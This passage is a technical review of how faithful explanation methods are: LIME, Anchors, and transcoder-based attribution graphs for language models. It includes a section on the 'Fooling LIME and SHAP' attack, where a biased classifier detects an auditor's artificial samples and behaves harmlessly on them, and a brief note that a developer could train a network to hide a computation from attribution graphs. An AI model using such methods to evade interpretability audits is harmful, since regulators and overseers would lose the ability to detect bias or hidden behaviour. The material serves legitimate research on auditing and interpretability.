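1. It describes the review as a list of words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent.
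2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability that the copy is positive.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
5. It picks a small number of words and fits a weighted sum of them to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on close copies count for more.

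The coefficients in this sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate surrogate, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. The kernel $\pi_x$ turns the distance $D$ between the copy and the original into a weight, and its width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ rules out any surrogate with more than $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the chosen words by least squares.

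Suppose the classifier gives the review "not bad" a 90% chance of being positive, "not" alone 40%, "bad" alone 10% and an empty review 50%. With equal weights on these four texts, the best-fitting sum is

$$g = 0.275 + 0.35\,[\text{not}] + 0.05\,[\text{bad}]$$

The coefficient of "not" averages two effects, since the word raises the probability by 0.8 next to "bad" and lowers it by 0.1 on its own. The surrogate gives the full review a probability of 0.675, well below the classifier's 0.9. A reader might also conclude that "not" makes reviews positive, which would probably be wrong for "not good".

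LIME can nevertheless expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy score.

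### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

The function $f(x)=|x|$ has a slope of 1 at $x=0.5$. A straight line fitted to equally weighted samples at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has the same slope. But if the samples are at $-1.5$, 0.5 and 2.5, the outputs are 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and the slope of the best line is

$$\frac{(-2)(1.5)+(0)(0.5)+(2)(2.5)}{(-2)^2+0^2+2^2} = \frac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

More generally, with samples at $0.5-s$, 0.5 and $0.5+s$, the slope is 1 as long as $s$ is at most 0.5, and $1/(2s)$ beyond that. Both slopes describe the function correctly, one close to the input and the other over a wide range. If an explanation gives a slope without the range, the reader can't tell which kind it is.

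The kernel does not necessarily fix this. With $\sigma=1$, each of the two distant samples gets a weight of only $e^{-4}\approx0.018$. The line now predicts 0.55 at the input, close to the black box's value of 0.5. Its slope is still 0.25, because the middle sample doesn't affect the slope and the two outer ones have equal weights. A surrogate can therefore be nearly right at the input but wrong about the effect of a small change to it.

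### Differences between runs, and what remains after averaging them out

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can disagree. If one run on $|x|$ draws 0, 0.5 and 1, the fitted slope is 1, but if another draws $-0.5$ instead of 0, the slope is 0.29. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant samples get little weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's coefficients settle down to as the number of samples grows. They studied the version for tables of data, with columns such as age and income. It divides each column into four bins and replaces each value with 1 if it is in the same bin as the explained input's value, and with 0 otherwise. For a linear black box with slope $a_j$ in column $j$, their formula for the coefficient amounts to

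$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(\text{average of } x_j \text{ inside the bin} - \text{average of } x_j \text{ outside it}\big)$$

where the averages are over the weighted samples. The random error around this value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many samples halve it.

They tested the formula on $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further columns that had no effect. Over 20 runs of 10,000 samples each, LIME's coefficients were close to 11.4 for the first column, $-4.1$ for the second and zero for the others. The coefficients identified the right columns and had the right signs, but the first was almost three times as large as the second in magnitude, although both columns have equally strong effects on the black box's output.

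When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel's width from 1 to 0.53, the second column disappeared from the explanation. This happens when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin, so that the average inside it equals the average outside. Drawing more samples would only bring the coefficient closer to zero. They also proved that the surrogate's prediction at the explained input generally has an error that extra samples don't remove.

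These results assume a linear black box and a distance measure slightly different from the one in the standard software. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended them to the software's default weights. For text, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derived the coefficients that LIME should give for a simple attention-based classifier, and five runs with default settings matched them well. Instability between runs therefore comes partly from limited computing time. Deciding which neighbourhood suits the user's question is harder, and Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to choose the kernel's width.

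### A biased classifier that looked harmless

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately exploited LIME's choice of samples. SHAP is a related method that estimates each variable's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other variables. The researchers imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier $f$ and expects a regulator to examine it with one of these methods. The company gives the regulator access to a different classifier:

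$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ ignores the sensitive variable.

One of their datasets, COMPAS, describes 6,172 defendants in Florida. There, $f$ predicted the risk of reoffending from race alone, while $\psi$ used a made-up variable unrelated to race. LIME made its copies by adding random noise to every column, which produced records unlike those of any real defendant. A standard classifier learned to tell these copies from real records. As a result, $e$ gave the same prediction as $f$ for every held-out defendant but behaved like $\psi$ on LIME's samples.

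For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from $-0.42$ to 0 and its coefficient for the made-up variable from 0 to 0.42. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the explanation shifted from the sensitive variable to a harmless one.

| Dataset | Sensitive variable | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | White share of the population | 100% | 100% |
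| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The classifiers built against it also matched $f$ less well, on 75% to 91% of held-out cases.

Changing the kernel's width did not stop the attack on LIME, because the width only changes the relative weights of the samples, and nearly all of them are artificial. Measuring how well the surrogate fits those samples would not have revealed the problem, because the surrogate was accurate on them. In the terms of the previous section, LIME's validation domain was the altered records and its application domain was real defendants, and the two hardly overlapped. A regulator would have found the bias just by comparing the predictions for real defendants of different races.

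### Repairs, and faults that persist

Artificial samples are also a problem when nobody is trying to deceive LIME. Deleting random words from a sentence often leaves ungrammatical text, and a classifier's response to that text may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary writing. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead replaces words with fluent alternatives from a language model. Its explanations scored 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a common measure of ranking quality. Other variants, such as GLIME and CALIME, also change how LIME samples. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to block Slack and colleagues' attack.

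The original faults are still common. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many variants, lists fidelity and stability among LIME's continuing challenges. How serious they are depends on the black box. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports that repeated LIME runs were very consistent for fault detection in energy systems. When a neural network predicted energy use, the explanations varied more for buildings near the boundary between two building types. The $|x|$ example would lead us to expect this, because near a boundary a few samples on the other side can change the fitted line considerably.

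LIME isn't always the cause of a poor score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) tested explanations by removing the variables they ranked highest. For a neural network, LIME's fidelity score fell from 0.98 with three variables removed to 0.73 with 82 removed, as it should if the top-ranked variables matter most. For XGBoost, a model that adds up many decision trees, the score stayed at 0.62 throughout. SHAP's score was also flat, so the cause was probably the model or the test rather than LIME's sampling.

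*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) found that LIME's local errors were larger and more variable than those of a non-linear surrogate. The comparison comes from the non-linear method's developers, as many comparisons in this field do, but the result is plausible because a non-linear surrogate can follow curvature that LIME's linear one can't. Users still can't tell from a better fit where the surrogate stops being accurate.

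### Anchors

The designers of LIME later proposed explanations that come with a stated range. In place of a weighted sum, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use a rule, such as "if the review contains *not* and *bad*, the classifier will call it positive". They judge a rule $A$ by two numbers:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,A(z)=1\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = P_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[A(z)=1\big]$$

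$\mathcal D$ generates altered inputs, and $A(z)=1$ means the rule applies to $z$. Among the inputs the rule applies to, precision is the share that get the same prediction as the original input. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the rule applies to.

We can use the four versions of "not bad" again, counting a probability above 50% as a positive prediction. The rule "contains *not*" applies to two versions, of which only one is positive, so its precision is 50%. The rule "contains *not* and *bad*" applies only to the full review, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 25%.

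The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds conditions one at a time. It runs the classifier on new samples until it establishes with 95% confidence that a rule's precision is at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, it ranks those with larger coverage higher.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what several models would do on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation, the results were:

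| Task | Correct predictions, LIME | Correct predictions, Anchors | Share answered, LIME | Share answered, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% |
| Questions about a first image | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% |
| Questions about a second image | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% |

With anchors, students made fewer predictions but were nearly always right. With LIME, they often applied an explanation to cases it did not fit. On the first image, 62% of their predictions were correct with no explanation, and a slightly smaller share were correct with LIME. After a second explanation on the income task, however, LIME users were right 90% of the time and Anchors users 87%.

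Anchors often cover very few cases. For one model that predicted re-arrest, an anchor applied to 4.8% of cases on average. Anchors also become long near a decision boundary. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics. Such a rule explains little about the model, but users can tell from it that they should not generalise.

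Precision and coverage also depend on $\mathcal D$. If the generated inputs are unlike real ones, a precision of 95% may not hold in use. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values named in the rule and take the rest from a real record, which should give more realistic samples than adding noise to every column. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the standard software minimises the length of a rule instead of directly maximising its coverage, on the grounds that shorter rules tend to cover more.

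### The local replacement model compared with LIME

LIME's surrogate can be wrong even at the input it explains, whereas the local replacement model matches the network exactly there. This match holds by construction, but the error nodes are more informative than a bad fit in LIME because they show the layers and words where the surrogate is inaccurate.

Researchers compute a local replacement model's attribution graph from one run of the network on the actual prompt, without random sampling, so repeating the calculation with the same transcoder gives the same graph. A different transcoder can give a different graph. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with ordinary transcoders. The transcoder's size also matters, since features tended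 to become more specific as it grew. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. There is no settled rule for choosing a transcoder, just as there is none for choosing the kernel width in LIME.

Graphs also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for five differently worded prompts that called for the same answer, covering 97 entities, and found that the features overlapped more than chance would predict. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs for the same concept shared a core of features across prompts but differed at the periphery. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used another tracing method, which selects the network's own components, and reported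 an overlap above 45% after rewording. If two circuits have 100 components each, an overlap of 45% means they share about 62. A conclusion about the shared core is therefore safer than one about a node that appears in only one graph. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) applies this idea by pooling scores over several phrasings and discarding features whose effects change direction between them.

The attack by Slack and colleagues would not work here in its original form, because researchers build the graph without feeding the network artificial inputs, and they also use its internal activations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a proof that a company can keep disguising an unfair model as long as auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. An attribution graph comes closer to direct inspection, but it is still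 a surrogate. A developer could try to hide a computation from the graph by training the network to perform it through attention, or in activity that transcoders reproduce badly. The second method would at least leave large error nodes.

The neighbourhood problem remains. The comparison with a Taylor approximation suggests the equivalent of a very narrow kernel, which gives a slope of 1 for $|x|$ at 0.5. A tiny network could compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At 0.5 only the first unit is active, so a graph of active units would show a single arrow with a slope of 1. That slope is correct for every positive $x$ and wrong for every negative $x$, where the second unit is active instead, but the graph would not show where the change happens. The local replacement model keeps its inactive features, which can still become active, but the graph normally leaves them out.

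This can hide an important part of an explanation. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that signal it can't answer, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. To explain a confident false answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph leaves them out by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

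Frozen attention causes similar omissions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" when that option is correct, but did not show how the network identified 1945 as correct. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can also drop an important variable. A different kernel width restores that variable, but no setting in the standard attribution graph restores the missing attention.

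### A precision and coverage statement for an attribution graph

In Anchors, a rule that lists every detail of the input is always valid, but it covers almost no other inputs. The local replacement model's exact match is similarly narrow, because it is guaranteed only for one prompt with no internal changes. To widen it, researchers would have to say which other cases they expect the explanation to fit and test a sample of them.

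They would need a source of new prompts $\mathcal D$, a condition $A$ that anyone can check before the test, and a prediction $C$ that they can test in the original network. The two numbers would be

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[C(z)=1\,\big|\,A(z)=1\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=P_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[A(z)=1\big]$$

For the "DAG" graph, $\mathcal D$ could generate fictional organisations with four-word names. The condition $A$ could be that the features for the initial letters are active and that error nodes carry less than a fifth of the influence on the output. The prediction $C$ could be that reversing the sign of the features for the third word stops the network from giving the correct acronym.

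Suppose researchers generate 1,000 such prompts and 400 meet the condition, so the coverage is about 40%. If the prediction holds for 388 of the 400, or 97%, they can say with 95% confidence that the precision is at least 95%. If they had tested only 100 and the prediction held for 97, they could claim only about 92%. They also have to choose $A$ before drawing these prompts, because otherwise they might pick a condition that happened to work well on this sample.

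The statement should include the size of the internal change. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a group of features, but the group for saying "A" needed five times that strength to have a visible effect. Success at one strength does not show that the surrogate is precise at another, so a statement could cover a range of strengths, with each test using one drawn at random.

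*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for a subset of a network's own parts whose output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given one. This amounts to a precision of 100% within that distance. It suits images, where every pixel can change slightly, better than text, where a word is either replaced or not. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees, with a stated confidence, that a component's place in a circuit will not change if someone edits up to a certain number of examples in the dataset used to find the circuit. This protects against an unlucky choice of examples, but the circuit could still be consistently wrong.

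For an attribution graph of a language model, a sampled statement is more practical, but it applies only to the kinds of prompts sampled. A sample of four-word names written in plain English would give no evidence about names with hyphens, or about an acronym requested halfway through a long conversation.

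## Testing whether the replacement computes in the same way as the network

Two programs can sort the same list in different ways. One might keep swapping neighbours that are out of order, while the other splits the list, sorts each half and merges them. Their outputs match on every list, so comparing outputs can't show which method a program uses. A replacement model could likewise agree with a network on every prompt but compute its outputs by different steps. Researchers use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the steps match, and they have to look inside both models to measure it.

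### Networks that behave alike

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two small networks of noisy on-off units. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. For a given input, both networks give each answer with the same probability, so even unlimited trials recording only inputs and answers could not show which network produced the data. But a recording of one interior unit favours the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recordings of all four units do so after about four trials.

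Networks trained on the same task can also learn different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units that encodes the answer in each network. To test a group, they copied its activations from a run on one string into a run on another. The group counted if the output changed to match the first string more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

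Language models that give the same answers can also rely on different parts of a prompt. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether open models can stand in for closed ones. On yes-or-no questions, every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The score for agreement about which parts of the prompt mattered was 0.451 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.168 when they deleted single words.

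A transcoder has less freedom than a separately trained model because it has to reproduce each MLP layer's output from that layer's true input. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring two sorting programs to hold the same partly sorted list after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But two toy models show that a transcoder can still compute differently from the network.

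### A feature that memorises one input

The network in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that is active on $p$ and outputs $p$:

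$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The features for the first three coordinates shifted so that they were inactive on $p$. The network itself has no unit for $p$ and processes it like any other input.

The sparsity penalty favours this memorisation because the network's own method needs three active features on $p$, one for each nonzero coordinate, while memorising needs only one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorising features formed.

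With only the first three coordinates, $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the memorising feature gives the right output at $(1,1,1)$. If the first coordinate falls to 0.9, the network returns $(0.9,1,1)$, but the feature returns $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. An attribution graph for $p$ would therefore show each output depending on all three inputs, although each of the network's outputs depends on only one.

Language models probably memorise some passages, and if so, a transcoder should have features for them. But Olah's example shows that finding such a feature in a transcoder is not enough to conclude that the network memorised anything.

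### A two-step circuit copied in one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, describes a different failure. The researchers set a network's weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is $+1$ for true or $-1$ for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

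If $a$ and $b$ differ, then $e+f=1$, and otherwise it is 0. The sum $g+h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features ever activated. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one learned to use $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

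A simplified lookup table for the final answer would be

$$i=\sum_{s,t\in\{+1,-1\}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big)$$

For $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, the term with $s=t=1$ is $4-3=1$ and the other three are zero. The table gives the correct output for all 16 inputs, but it does not compute the intermediate results $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. If we cut the link between the layers so that these never reach the second layer, the network always outputs false, but the table's output does not change.

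Training favours this shortcut because a feature can write to additional layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. The penalty uses the length of the single vector formed by concatenating the feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, adding another of length 1 for a second layer raises the joint length only to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, whereas a separate feature for the second layer would add a full 1. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap. With the constant $c$ and the activations equal to 1, the additional decoder vector adds $\tanh(1.41)-\tanh(1)\approx0.13$ to the penalty, compared with 0.76 for a separate feature. Transcoders that instead limit the number of active features don't penalise additional decoder vectors at all.

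The paper suggests adding up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that two vectors of length 1 would carry a penalty of 2. The researchers had not tested this, and a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, but the transcoder could still merge steps that are close together.

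### Signs of the shortcut in language models

If cross-layer transcoders take this shortcut in real networks, they should use many features in early layers and few in late ones. The researchers found this pattern, which they call depth collapse, in GPT-2 small. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When each layer had its own transcoder, the number of active features was similar across layers.

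In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. Different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides partial support from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where early layers seem to take over some of the later layers' work, but much less of it than in GPT-2. The paper's cross-layer transcoder has 360 active features per token and can distribute them freely over 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 features, more than its low reconstruction error seems to justify, and the last layer received only 0.9. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and in the middle of the network,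 the layers that were hardest to reconstruct generally received the most features.

A surrogate can show any of these patterns and still be faithful. Late layers may need few features because they mostly strengthen signals that are already there, and cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge such repetition. But it is hard to tell repetition from a real intermediate step. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the chain of Copenhagen features also activates a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues note that the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the network, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

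Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can support conflicting explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph built with per-layer transcoders includes features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines general knowledge of language with some memorisation. The cross-layer graph has no similar verb features, and most of its paths lead straight back to individual words, which would suggest that the model only memorised the passage.

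The researchers tested the verb features on other text. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the model can use something like these features, but it doesn't establish how much they matter for the real licence. The per-layer graph could also be wrong, and there is no known circuit to compare it against.

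### Differences that never change an output

Some commenters doubted that the paper's toy example mattered. One wanted to see an input on which the surrogate and the network give different outputs, and argued that unfaithfulness is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Another asked why the choice of circuit matters if a single layer could do the whole task. The researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than generalisation. For example, two systems could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication.

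The simplified lookup table shows how hard it can be to find an input on which two mechanisms give different outputs. It agrees with the network on all 16 training inputs and whenever $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all between $-1$ and 1. The two can disagree outside that range. For example, when $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0.

The table is safe to use for predicting the network's outputs if nobody will ever give the network such inputs. But it could mislead someone who wants to edit the network or monitor its intermediate results. They would expect removing the signal for "a XOR b" to leave the answer unchanged, but the network could then never answer true. Most people use attribution graphs to learn about internal steps, so an error about those steps matters to them even if it never affects an ordinary output.

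### Disturbing the surrogate and the network in the same way

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing an internal state and checking whether the network responds as the surrogate predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their main examples. But some successful predictions are uninformative. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on a later feature depends on fixed weights. The researchers use the same weights to draw the arrow between the two features, so an experiment that measures this effect is almost certain to confirm the arrow.

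The useful evidence comes from indirect effects. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but it will weaken C and make the word less likely only if the network passes the change on as the graph predicts.

One test used the sum 36+59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly as 95. The graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the answer became 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results suggest that the two paths are separate, but they don't show that the graph can predict exact results.

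For a broader test, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. They compared these changes with each feature's influence on the others in the graph, including influence through indirect paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the test ignored the direction of each change, so a graph that predicted an increase where the network showed a decrease would have scored just as well.

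A third test compared the whole local replacement model with the network. The researchers made the same change to the residual stream in both, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes at later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. A predicted change of the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the true one would give both figures, since its cosine similarity is 0.8 and its squared error is $1+1-2(0.8)=0.4$ of the true change's squared length.

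The match became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible, since the original network rescales its residual stream after a change and the surrogate does not. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism, since larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but were slightly less faithful in the direction of the changes and much less faithful in their size.

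These results are less encouraging than the individual examples, but the tests in those examples were easier to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at whether other features rose or fell, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Claims about what a feature does over the next few layers have reasonable support. A claim about a long chain needs its own experiment, ideally with the size of the change and the layers chosen in advance.

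### Matching the Jacobian

Olah suggests training transcoders to respond to small changes as the MLP does. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The method adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the three-coordinate example, each output of the network depends only on its own input, so at $p$ the Jacobians are

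$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The reconstruction error at $p$ is zero, but the Jacobian penalty is 6.

Calculating whole Jacobians would take far too long for a large network. Olah instead uses a random vector $v$ and penalises $\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v-J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\rVert^2$, which is quick to compute. If the entries of $v$ are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the average of this penalty equals the full penalty. In the example, it is 12 when all three entries have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6.

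The Jacobian is related to the mechanism because, in a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active units:

$$J(x)=\sum_{k\ \text{active}} d_k\,e_k^{\top}$$

where $e_k$ holds unit $k$'s input weights and $d_k$ its output weights. Reordering the units makes no difference, and neither does doubling a unit's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian thus ignores differences in how someone happens to write down the weights, but it changes when different units become active. In Olah's toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

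A transcoder can artificially match the network's Jacobian by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature is barely active, so it adds little to the output or to a penalty on total activation, but its large weights still contribute fully to the Jacobian. A tanh penalty makes this harder because it is closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

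A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's may not be desirable. Suppose the network spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When the concept is active, the MLP's Jacobian will have one strong component for it and, by Olah's estimate, nine weak ones for the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would copy side effects of how the network stores concepts, and its features would be harder to interpret. Nobody knows how close the match should be, and Olah describes the proposal as preliminary.

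The method also can't distinguish between two mechanisms that compute the same function. For example, the two formulas for $|x|$ in the discussion of error bounds have the same Jacobian everywhere except at zero, where neither has one. Matching Jacobians therefore cannot show that the surrogate's units correspond to the network's, though it does rule out surrogates that are right at the training inputs but respond wrongly to small changes around them.

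### Features that are really neurons

Comparing the replacement's weights with the network's can provide some of that missing evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In 13 open transcoders, these "neuron features" made up a small part of most dictionaries but were active far more often than other features. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

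The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. For the two matrices above, it would be 0.58. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was only about 0.3. The similarity was about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together. Small changes to the layer's input therefore affect most of the transcoder's features in ways that have little to do with the MLP.

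Many of the other features also seem to depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. With one training method, features that didn't match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions. With another, most active features moved well away from theirs, so this result may partly reflect the training method.

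Some neuron features affect the network's performance. When the researchers removed the contributions of the features involved in addition in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. A graph built from such features is better supported, because researchers can identify the part of the network that each feature describes.

The remaining features could still be useful. Transcoders often have a feature for a particular two-word phrase, but there is almost never a neuron for one. In one test, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases. The network might represent such phrases across many neurons, or the transcoder might have learned a pattern in the text that the MLP doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes to the input, so large interventions on these features might still show that they matter.

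Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is weaker. In two of them, features that wrote more to later layers matched neurons less well. The researchers take this as a sign of unfaithfulness, but a feature that correctly combines computation from several layers would also fail to match any single neuron.

### A language model with known units

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true units, so researchers can't say how many of them a transcoder has found. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model whose true units are known. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. This is the kind of structure that transcoders assume.

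The researchers trained a transcoder on the middle layer and gave it the same number of features and the same limit of eight, so a perfect copy was possible. Its normalised error was only 0.01, meaning it reproduced 99% of the variance. But when they matched each neuron's output vector with the most similar one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so the transcoder learned a lot about the true units, though it did not recover many of them accurately.

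One possible reason is that rarely active neurons contribute little to the average error, so training does little to improve how well the transcoder copies them. The average of 0.709 doesn't show whether this happened, since it could come from good copies of some neurons and poor copies of others, or from mediocre copies of all of them.

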